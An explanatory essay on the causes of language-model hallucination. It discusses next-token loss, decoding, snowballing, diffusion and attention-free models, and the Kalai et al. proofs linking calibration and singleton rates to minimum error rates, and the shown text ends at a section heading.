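# Next-token pretraining as a cause of hallucination, and the evidence from hallucination-linked neurons

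## Hallucination, language-model training and neurons: the basics

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it hallucinates when it presents a plausible falsehood as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-source models of the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. On 11 May 2025, they asked it three times to give the day and month only if it knew them. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The answers were in the right format and gave no sign of being guesses.

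Hallucination here means a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. This wording closely follows OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper. The definition excludes gibberish, because it isn't plausible, and lucky guesses, because they aren't false. If DeepSeek-V3 had given the right date, its answer would not count as a hallucination, even if the model had arrived at it in exactly the same way. The definition also excludes fiction and answers the model says are guesses, because neither is presented as fact.

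Contradicting the prompt is a different fault from hallucination, though the two often coincide. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The prompt contains the right answer, which is 1. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination, and an error about the outside world, such as the wrong birthday, an extrinsic one. The miscount meets the definition above because it is false, but a missing fact doesn't explain it.

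A model can also repeat an error from its training data. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of training text for the origins of models' false statements. When models recommended software packages that do not exist, the invented names often already appeared in the training text. Copied errors and new ones both count as hallucinations by the definition, and a reader could not tell them apart from the answer alone. But they have different causes, since a model that repeats a common mistake has learned its training text accurately. Kalai and colleagues therefore assume error-free training text in their proofs, to find out whether errors would appear anyway.

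Simply failing at a task is less closely related to hallucination. A program that runs too slowly is a bad answer to a request for fast code, but it contains no false claim.

### The dispute over the word

Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where around 2019 it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With chatbots, output came to be judged against facts about the world, and some recent work extends the term to the actions of AI agents. Liu and colleagues show that these usages can conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and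 has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify which world counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. They also distinguish hallucination from planning errors, which a model can make even when its picture of the world is accurate.

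Other papers define hallucination differently. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logical contradictions and content without a reliable basis. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so.

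Kim and colleagues later divided confident errors into two kinds. They call an error a semantic illusion if rewording the question or changing how the model samples its answer produces the correct response, and a confabulation if no such change does. The label depends on how many changes researchers try, since one more rewording might produce the correct response. The distinction matters for any theory that hallucinations come from missing knowledge, because a semantic illusion shows that the model could already produce the fact.

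The narrower definition suits this subject because the main theoretical work and the main neuron study both examine roughly what it covers. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid what they call "definitional tangles" by proving results about an abstract set of errors, which hold whichever errors the set contains.

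### How developers make a language model

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model receives an enormous body of text, and training adjusts it to give high probability to each token that comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, a model may receive DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters, which probably explains part of the trouble with counting the letters in it. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and gets the count right. OpenAI points out that the pretraining text has no labels for true and false.

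Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the words "Adam Kalai was born on", it is likely to add a date. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into a useful assistant.

Most companies keep the details private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage added 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage accustomed the model to long documents. That completed the base model. Post-training then had three steps:

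- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses;
- preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, for instance because a program can confirm the answer.

For the larger of the two model sizes, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. These stages overlap in content, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A trait of this base model therefore may not come from ordinary web text.

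### Feed-forward neurons

A neural network consists of many small processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. Training changes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the units are called neurons because they are loosely inspired by the brain. The name does not imply a closer resemblance.

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes its parts. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block processes each position on its own. Each block adds its output to the vector,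 and the model uses the final vector to compute probabilities for the next token.

Feed-forward neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward block. Call the incoming vector x. Neuron j has a set of input weights, kⱼ, and a set of output weights, vⱼ. It computes one number, its activation:

aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

Here kⱼ · x is large when the incoming vector matches the pattern in the input weights, and σ is a fixed function that typically pushes negative values towards zero. The neuron contributes aⱼvⱼ to the output, and the block's output is the sum of these contributions. Many recent models give each neuron a second set of input weights and multiply the two results, so that aⱼ = σ(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x), but the neuron's role is the same.

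Researchers often think of these blocks as a kind of memory, in which input weights detect a pattern and output weights write the associated knowledge back into the vector. They are therefore a natural place to look for the source of factual errors. But a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, since networks represent more features than they have neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that hallucinations can be predicted from fewer than one in a thousand neurons. Those neurons may also respond to other things, so the result doesn't establish what else they do.

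### Calibration, abstention and AUROC

Calibration means that probabilities match outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of such days. A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text, but the text it produces may not mention them. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday would be well calibrated if it gave each date a probability of 1/365. But if it picked a date using those probabilities, it would still state the date as fact, and it would be wrong 364 times in 365.

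Abstention means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to state a fact. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The older model got slightly more questions right, 24% against 22%, so it would rank higher if only correct answers counted.

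AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two groups, here hallucinations and correct answers. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the detector scores a random hallucination higher than a random correct answer four times in five; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure does not require a cut-off score for flagging an answer as a hallucination. Gao and colleagues use it for that reason when they apply a detector from a post-trained model to its base model, where neurons may activate at different strengths. However, AUROC does not measure how many false alarms the detector would raise in practice.

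### Four claims about the cause

"Hallucination comes from next-token prediction" can mean several things, and the evidence that would support one of them may have no bearing on another.

The claim that next-token pretraining causes hallucination may mean that the fault lies in producing text one token at a time. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, gives a popular version of this view, contrasting the prediction of plausible continuations with the retrieval of verified facts. A stricter version is that a model's earlier words can leave it no good way to finish a sentence, as when it has already written "Adam Kalai was born on". Kalai and colleagues disagree. They reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word choices. It is therefore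 unclear whether a model that composed entire sentences at once would hallucinate less.

Kalai and colleagues instead blame density estimation, the fitting of a probability distribution to data. Next-token training is one way of doing this for text. On their view, a model that fitted the same text another way would also err, and the question is whether the mathematics supports this under conditions that real models meet. Authors easily confuse this claim with the one about single tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute hallucination to the next-token objective and cite the 2025 paper in support, although its stated scope is density estimation in general. The abstract of the *Nature* version by Kalai and colleagues refers to "next-word prediction", which may add to the confusion.

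*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* treats the prediction task and the training text as separate influences on a model. The text may contribute to hallucination by omitting a fact or getting it wrong. But Ravichander and colleagues also found that models named the wrong colleges for US senators even though the correct information was often in the training data. These findings leave open how much hallucination would go away if developers changed only the text and kept the objective.

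The remaining claim is that post-training causes hallucination. Perhaps a base model's probabilities reflect its ignorance reasonably well, and later training teaches it to answer confidently anyway. If so, a base model and its post-trained version should handle the same unknown fact differently. Lamba and colleagues sort causes into data, training and inference (when a finished model generates text). This scheme puts pretraining and fine-tuning in the same category, so it cannot distinguish between them as causes.

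More than one of these claims may be true. Kalai and colleagues, for example, argue that pretraining causes hallucinations and that hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models afterwards.

### Three meanings of "structural"

People also call hallucination structural, or built in. This can mean that every base model has it, that training can't remove it, or that it is located in a specific part of the network. These meanings are independent, so a fault could be present in every base model and disappear in post-training, or it could resist all training while being spread across the entire network.

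In its mildest sense, "inevitable" means that every base model hallucinates, regardless of who made it or what text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues defend something close to this for well-calibrated base models, and they explicitly limit the inevitability to base models. The open questions are how far their conditions hold in practice and how large the resulting error rate is.

A much stronger claim is that no training could ever remove hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known argument for this, from "Hallucination is Inevitable", which defines hallucination within a formal world of computable functions. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample, a system that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but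 few people would want to use it. The practical question is whether training can produce a model that abstains when it should and still answers a wide range of questions.

Finally, "structural" can mean that hallucination is located in fixed components, such as a particular set of neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) distinguishes detection, which requires only that some neurons carry a usable signal, from localisation in the strong sense, which requires that those specific neurons and no others encode the behaviour. Assessing the strong claim would involve checking whether the same neurons are identified when the questions change, and whether a different set would have predicted the errors equally well.

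## What the next-token loss rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the training text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. A token's loss, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, is zero when this probability is 1 and becomes large as it approaches 0. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to other tokens leaves less for the correct one.

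### A birthday the model never saw

Suppose an obituary gives a woman's birthday, and the model has read nothing about her before and has no way to work out the date. For simplicity, suppose also that every day of a 365-day year is equally likely. After "was born on", the model's best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365. The loss is then ln 365, or about 5.90 nats, whichever date follows. If the model instead put half its probability on 10 September and split the rest evenly among the other dates, the average loss would rise to about 6.57 nats. So far, the loss rewards a prediction that accurately reflects the model's lack of information. As with Kalai's birthday, the falsehood appears when a program draws one date from the prediction and prints it.

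Admitting ignorance also raises the loss when the text gives a date. If the model moves half the probability to "I don't know", or to words with the same effect, each date is left with 1/730 and the loss rises to about 6.59 nats. If every such passage gives a date, the loss is lowest when "I don't know" has zero probability.

Some passages do say that a date is unknown. Suppose 30% of them do, and let u be the probability the model gives to that statement. The average cost is then

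−0.3 ln u − 0.7 ln((1 − u)/365)

which is lowest at u = 0.3, where it comes to about 4.74 nats. A model that put 90% on "unknown" would be far more honest about what it knows, but its average cost would be about 5.77 nats. The best predictor still states a date 70% of the time, and nearly all of those dates are false. The 30% comes from the writers. Someone writing an obituary can usually ask the family, and the model can't, but the loss pulls the model towards the writer's rate of admitting ignorance anyway. The formal model of Kalai and colleagues includes the same feature, a fixed probability for each question that the text answers it instead of saying "I don't know".

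The same pressure from the loss tends to make a base model calibrated. If the statements that a model puts above some probability threshold have a higher combined probability than their real share of the text, scaling those probabilities down a little would lower the loss, so training should already have done it. Kalai and colleagues use this argument in their proofs that models fitted to text must sometimes make errors.

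Real training only partly follows this pattern. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies, each with a birthdate and five other attributes. The loss on these attributes first fell to the level a model would reach by predicting each value according to how common it is, regardless of the person, which corresponds to ln 365 in the example. It stayed there for a period nearly proportional to the number of people, then fell again as the models learned individual facts. As soon as they learned those facts, they became overconfident about people they had never seen.

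The best prediction is therefore close to uniform, but a trained model may be more confident than that. One likely reason is that the invented population was fixed, so after a while the training data contained hardly any new names, and confident guesses about unfamiliar people added almost nothing to the loss. Web text keeps introducing new people, so ordinary pretraining should discourage such guesses more strongly.

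### Whether the loss favours truth

The next-token loss has no term for truth. In their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) write that maximum likelihood, another name for minimising this loss, does not explicitly penalise factual errors. This is more careful than the common claim that the loss does not distinguish true from false, because the loss favours true continuations where the text is true and repetitive. If 99 passages in 100 name Paris as the capital of France, the loss is lowest when Paris gets 99% of the probability, and moving any of that to Lyon raises it. Kalai and colleagues make a related point in their plain-language article, where they explain that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, while nothing about a pet predicts its birthday.

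*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether the loss favours truth beyond its frequency in the text. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) gave it 59%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the answers. Models of up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast, although models slightly favoured the correct solutions over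 one false rule of a different design.

Frequency mattered more. When solutions by the false rule outnumbered correct ones four to one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. The problems were artificial, so the 59% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in web text. Still, the common statement looks too strong where a fact is repeated or the errors about it are scattered, and about right for a popular mistake that people make in the same way. A birthday that appears once or not at all gives the model no repetition to learn from.

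### Choosing one continuation

The loss shapes the probabilities of possible next tokens, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to produce text. Decoding can choose tokens randomly according to their probabilities, or it can always choose the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. A setting called temperature adjusts between these two methods, and a temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding.

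Greedy decoding helps when wrong answers are scattered, because each wrong answer then has only a small share of the probability. In Krestnikov's experiments, 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems this way, against 35.5% for models trained on a consistent false rule. Greedy decoding can't help with the unknown birthday, because the most probable of 365 nearly equally likely dates is still almost certainly wrong. It only makes the model give the same wrong date every time.

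Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can even prevent a model from admitting ignorance. Suppose someone asks when the woman was born, and the model gives 30% to "I don't know" and 70% to answers of the form "She was born on …", with about 0.2% for each date. "I don't know" is by far the most probable complete answer. But all the answers with dates start with "She", which therefore has a 70% probability as the first token, so greedy decoding picks it and goes on to give a date.

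Surveys differ on which decoding settings contribute to hallucination. Alansari and Luqman point to random sampling, which sometimes picks improbable words, while Lamba and colleagues warn that greedy and low-temperature decoding can reinforce a wrong association and carry an early error forward. Both effects are possible, but the measured difference can be small. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), a model that answers questions about images hallucinated in 34% of cases with greedy decoding and 35% with one form of random sampling. This result is an imperfect guide to how models handle facts they don't know, because the evidence for an image question is in the picture.

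### One token at a time

Working token by token can change the output, as the greedy example shows, but it doesn't change what the loss measures. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a model first chooses the month, March has a probability of 31/365, and the 12th, given March, has a probability of 1/31. The product is again 1/365, and the two losses, about 2.47 and 3.43 nats, add up to the same 5.90. Sampling from the model's probabilities also gives each date the same chance, whether the model chooses the date in one step or two.

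Kalai and colleagues use this equivalence to reject the one-word-at-a-time explanation, but they note that the equivalence is statistical and ignores computation. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, so it may have to commit to an answer before it has done enough.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested such cases by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models gave the answer in the first word and then explained it. GPT-4 answered, for instance, that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers presented the false claims from these explanations separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Raising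 the temperature made little difference. Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the errors sharply, and eliminated them on one of the three sets of questions.

These models are now old, but the loss makes the mechanism easy to understand. In ordinary text, a writer who has just said that a number isn't prime goes on to give its factors, so after a model has wrongly answered "No", a false factorisation is a likely continuation. Alansari and Luqman describe a further problem called exposure bias. During training the model always continues text from the corpus rather than its own output, so it gets little training in recovering from the mistakes it makes in use.

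It is less clear how much hallucination starts this way. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked about as well, which weakens the evidence for snowballing. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. The first error did influence what came next, but it rarely took the place of a correct answer that the model could give when asked directly. These were obscure questions from SimpleQA, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose claims that the models could check, so the two results are compatible.

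*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for snowballing, arguing that missing knowledge is not enough to explain hallucination in long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models' errors were more clustered, but despite what the title suggests, these models made fewer errors after both kinds of claim. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest, which implies that the chance after an unsupported claim fell from roughly 80% to 50%.

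Clustering alone doesn't show that one error causes the next, since neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti therefore also used a stronger model to reshape the weaker model's probabilities at points where the two disagreed, which removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. He kept the average disagreement between the models fixed to separate this effect from a transfer of knowledge. But the stronger model still influenced which tokens became less likely, so it may still have passed on some knowledge. The result shows that later errors can be prevented, but it is less convincing evidence that the weaker model could have avoided them by itself.

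### Language models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models offer a way to test whether left-to-right writing is the main cause of hallucination. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right, using the words on both sides of each blank. Developers train them by hiding tokens in real text and rewarding the model for giving those tokens high probability. These models should hallucinate much less if left-to-right writing is the main cause, but they should have the same trouble with an unknown birthday if the cause is fitting a distribution to text.

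*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with two ordinary models of similar size. All four were base models run at temperature zero. The table shows the share of attempted answers to precise factual questions that were wrong, and how often the models accepted a question about something that does not exist.

| Model | Type | Wrong answers | Accepted a non-existent thing |
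|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on both measures, so left-to-right writing is not necessary for hallucination. These results don't establish that diffusion makes hallucination worse, because neither comparison isolates its effect. LLaDA and LLaMA learned from different text. Dream started from Qwen's weights, so their knowledge is better matched, but Dream also inherited the results of next-token training. Some of the extra errors also aren't hallucinations in the sense used here, because a reader wouldn't mistake them for plausible facts. Annotators examined 200 faulty outputs from the diffusion models and found stray symbols and unfinished fragments in 60% of LLaDA's and 44% of Dream's. They also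 found that 58% of Dream's drifted into an unrelated subject.

Snowballing also affects these models. Guo and Tan point out that the versions they tested cannot change a word once they have filled it in, although a diffusion model could in principle revise an early mistake after generating the rest of the sentence. LLaDA also filled in its blanks mostly from left to right and did not improve when given more steps, while Dream used a freer order and did improve.

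Models that describe images give a more mixed result. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) measured the share of objects named in captions that were missing from the picture. The share was 19.6% for the diffusion model Dimple and 14.5% for LLaVA-Next, a left-to-right model with the same training data. Making Dimple write from left to right, without retraining, lowered its share to 16.2%. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest share, at 11.7%. The differences between individual models are as large as the difference between the two methods.

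A cleaner experiment would train both kinds of model from scratch on the same factual text. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both on identical data for the same number of steps. But the data were simple, invented children's stories, which contain few facts to check, and the study compared the models' fluency and variety.

### Blaming attention

A rival view blames the transformer's attention mechanism. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that attention relates words only to other words. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that human understanding also rests on a lived sense of time, mood and concern. If a model is told that Aristotle learned from Galileo and asked how this shaped his philosophy, it may write a fluent account because the two names and the subject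 of astronomy often occur together. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the same model often gives the right dates when asked directly, and that the best models of 2025 were less likely to make this mistake.

Their argument doesn't clearly separate the role of attention from that of the other three mechanisms they list, which are token-by-token generation, the training objective and fine-tuning. Most of what they say about fluent but false text would apply to any model trained on the same loss, with or without attention. A transformer can also decline to answer, although they claim it can't. It has to produce some token, but the tokens can spell out "I don't know", as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on about half of the SimpleQA questions.

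More technical versions of the view differ on what attention does wrong. Ji (2025), in *Credal Transformer*, says it creates false certainty by turning ambiguous scores into a single set of weights. Alansari and Luqman report the opposite concern, that attention spreads too thinly over long texts. That could explain a mistake in summarising a long document, but is unlikely to explain a wrong answer to a one-line question about a birthday. Ji's replacement for standard attention reduced confident errors on unanswerable questions by making the model abstain, but it could have done so without removing the original cause of those errors.

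The best test is to replace attention and keep the training text the same. Sadi and colleagues did this by comparing pairs of existing models trained on the same text. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba carries information forward in a running summary. On 200 SimpleQA questions, the largest Pythia and the largest Mamba each got three right, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. With scores that low, the test could have missed a modest effect of attention on recall. But Zucchet and colleagues found the same stages of learning, including the long plateau before the model learns individual facts, when they replaced attention with recurrent layers, which work more like Mamba.

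Attention did make a difference when the prompt contained a falsehood. Sadi and colleagues placed a false line, such as one giving Sydney as Australia's capital, among true statements and then asked about it. The largest Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the largest Mamba in 566, and a gap remained for facts that both models knew. But the prompt began with examples telling the models to answer only from the text, so repeating the falsehood arguably followed the instructions. This experiment tests how much a model relies on text in its prompt. On the unknown birthday question, where the prompt contains no misleading text, models with and without attention failed alike.

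## Proofs that models fitted to text must sometimes err

The obituary example covers a single question, but a general proof that trained models make errors must account for language models that never do. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites error-free text it has memorised. A model whose probabilities exactly matched those of true text would also state none, though it would need far more training text than anyone could supply. To work out what separates an ordinary trained model from these exceptions, Kalai and colleagues compared producing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

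### The Is-It-Valid problem

A finite set of plausible statements consists of valid statements, V, and errors, E. "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is in V, and so is "I don't know". "There is 1 G in CAT" is in E, as is any statement that gives someone the wrong birthday. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in V and E. For each statement x, p(x) is its probability in the source of the training text, and q(x) is the probability that the trained model produces it. The training text contains no errors, so p(x) is 0 for every statement in E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a statement in E.

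In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier, which is a program that sorts items into groups, must label statements as valid or not. Half the time it receives a statement drawn from the training source, which contains only valid statements. The other half, it receives an error from E, with every error equally likely. Its misclassification rate, mis, is the share of statements it labels wrongly. Random guessing would give a rate of 1/2.

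Any language model can serve as a classifier in this test. Work out the probability q(x) that the model gives to the statement, and label the statement valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and an error if it is not. Kalai and colleagues prove that every model satisfies

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at this one threshold. The middle term is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. So if a model's probabilities separate valid statements from errors poorly, the model must also produce errors, unless it is poorly calibrated.

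The proof considers statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier can only go wrong by accepting an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. In this group, the model's error rate is therefore at least double the misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives b, the share of the training source that lies below the threshold. The model's output falls below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them in this group and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least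 b − δ − |V|/|E|, is errors. Adding the errors from the two groups gives the bound.

To check the bound on the unknown birthday, suppose as before that the text gives a date 70% of the time and otherwise says the date is unknown. The model assigns 30% probability to "I don't know" and splits the other 70% evenly among 365 dates, or about 0.19% each. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The classifier therefore accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date. Rejecting the right date makes it wrong on 35% of the test. The only answer above the threshold has a 30% probability in both the model and the text, so δ is zero. With two valid answers, the bound is 0.70 − 2/364, or about 69.5%. The model's actual error rate is 0.70 × 364/365, or about 69.8%.

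### Miscalibration at one threshold

Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

δ is the difference between how often the model produces such statements and how often they occur in the training source. An auditor could estimate it by sampling from both and counting. It is a weak test of calibration, like checking a weather forecaster only on days when the forecast chance of rain was above a single fixed threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability would pass with δ = 0, despite having learned nothing from the training text.

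Pretraining tends to make δ small because, as explained earlier, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would otherwise lower the loss. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, give a short derivation. Multiply the probability of every statement in A by 1 + α, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The average loss changes by

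ln(1 + α q(A)) − p(A) ln(1 + α)

The slope of this expression at α = 0 is q(A) − p(A), which is δ apart from its sign. If the model's weights allow this kind of adjustment, the slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so δ must be zero too.

Real models only approximate these conditions. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration of the statements a model generates. The proofs require the second kind. Zucchet and colleagues' small models also became overconfident about people absent from their training data, so δ may not always be small.

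Overconfidence weakens the bound but does not necessarily reduce errors. Suppose the text always gives a date, and the model puts half its probability on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Then δ is 0.5 and the bound falls to 50%, but the model is still wrong more than 99% of the time.

The three models that never err all satisfy the bound. The perfect model is also a nearly perfect classifier, so the bound does not require it to err. The model that only answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 if that answer is rare in the text. The memoriser that Horokh and Rizzo consider recites every valid statement, so it makes no classification mistakes and has a δ of zero. A real memoriser would have seen only a sample, and would avoid errors by fitting the source badly. New text from the same source would sometimes contain valid statements outside that sample, and the memoriser's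 δ equals the probability of those statements as long as possible errors outnumber the training examples.

### Facts without a pattern

The harder it is to tell valid statements from errors, the larger the bound. Decent models learn spelling easily, so the bound for spelling errors is small. Sometimes the difficulty comes from the model's design, as with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. A trigram model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", because it uses only the words "out of" to predict what comes next. It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and Kalai and colleagues show that its average error rate on the pair is at least 1/2, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation, so errors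 of this kind can disappear as models improve.

A better model design doesn't help with facts such as birthdays if the training data lack the information. In Kalai and colleagues' definition of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Each question also has a fixed probability of being answered when it appears in the text, and otherwise the response is "I don't know". The training data consist of N examples, each a question with a response. A question is a singleton if it is answered in exactly one example, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

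Singletons indicate how much the training data have missed. If one example is removed at random, its fact will be absent from the rest exactly when it was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example from the same source would state a fact missing from the training data. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass and the estimate the Good–Turing estimator, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

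The rest of the proof concerns the unseen facts. The training data contain no information about their answers, so the model would be the same whichever answers were correct. One can therefore imagine someone choosing the correct answers at random after training has finished. Whatever labels the classifier gives to the possible dates, its average misclassification rate on these questions is then 1/2. The main bound doubles this, so the error rate has to be about as large as the missing mass, and hence about as large as the singleton rate. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

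err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

No one could prove a much higher minimum. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response would appear in the text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates per person.

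| Training examples | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Maximum for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the formula is negative) | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With a million examples, the sampling term subtracts 0.118 from the minimum, so the theorem is informative only for large training sets, such as those used for language models. Miscalibration (δ) also lowers the minimum. At 100 million examples, a δ of 0.05 would reduce it from 0.18 to 0.13, and a δ of 0.18 would remove it.

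Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary omits the small terms and is easy to misread. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people, so most people's birthdays can be singletons even when the rate is low. If 100 examples mention 20 people once each and 10 people eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, but two-thirds of the people are singletons. The error rate also weights each question by how often it occurs in the text. If obscure people make up a larger share of users' questions than of the text, users should expect more errors.

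### The earlier theorem and what drives it

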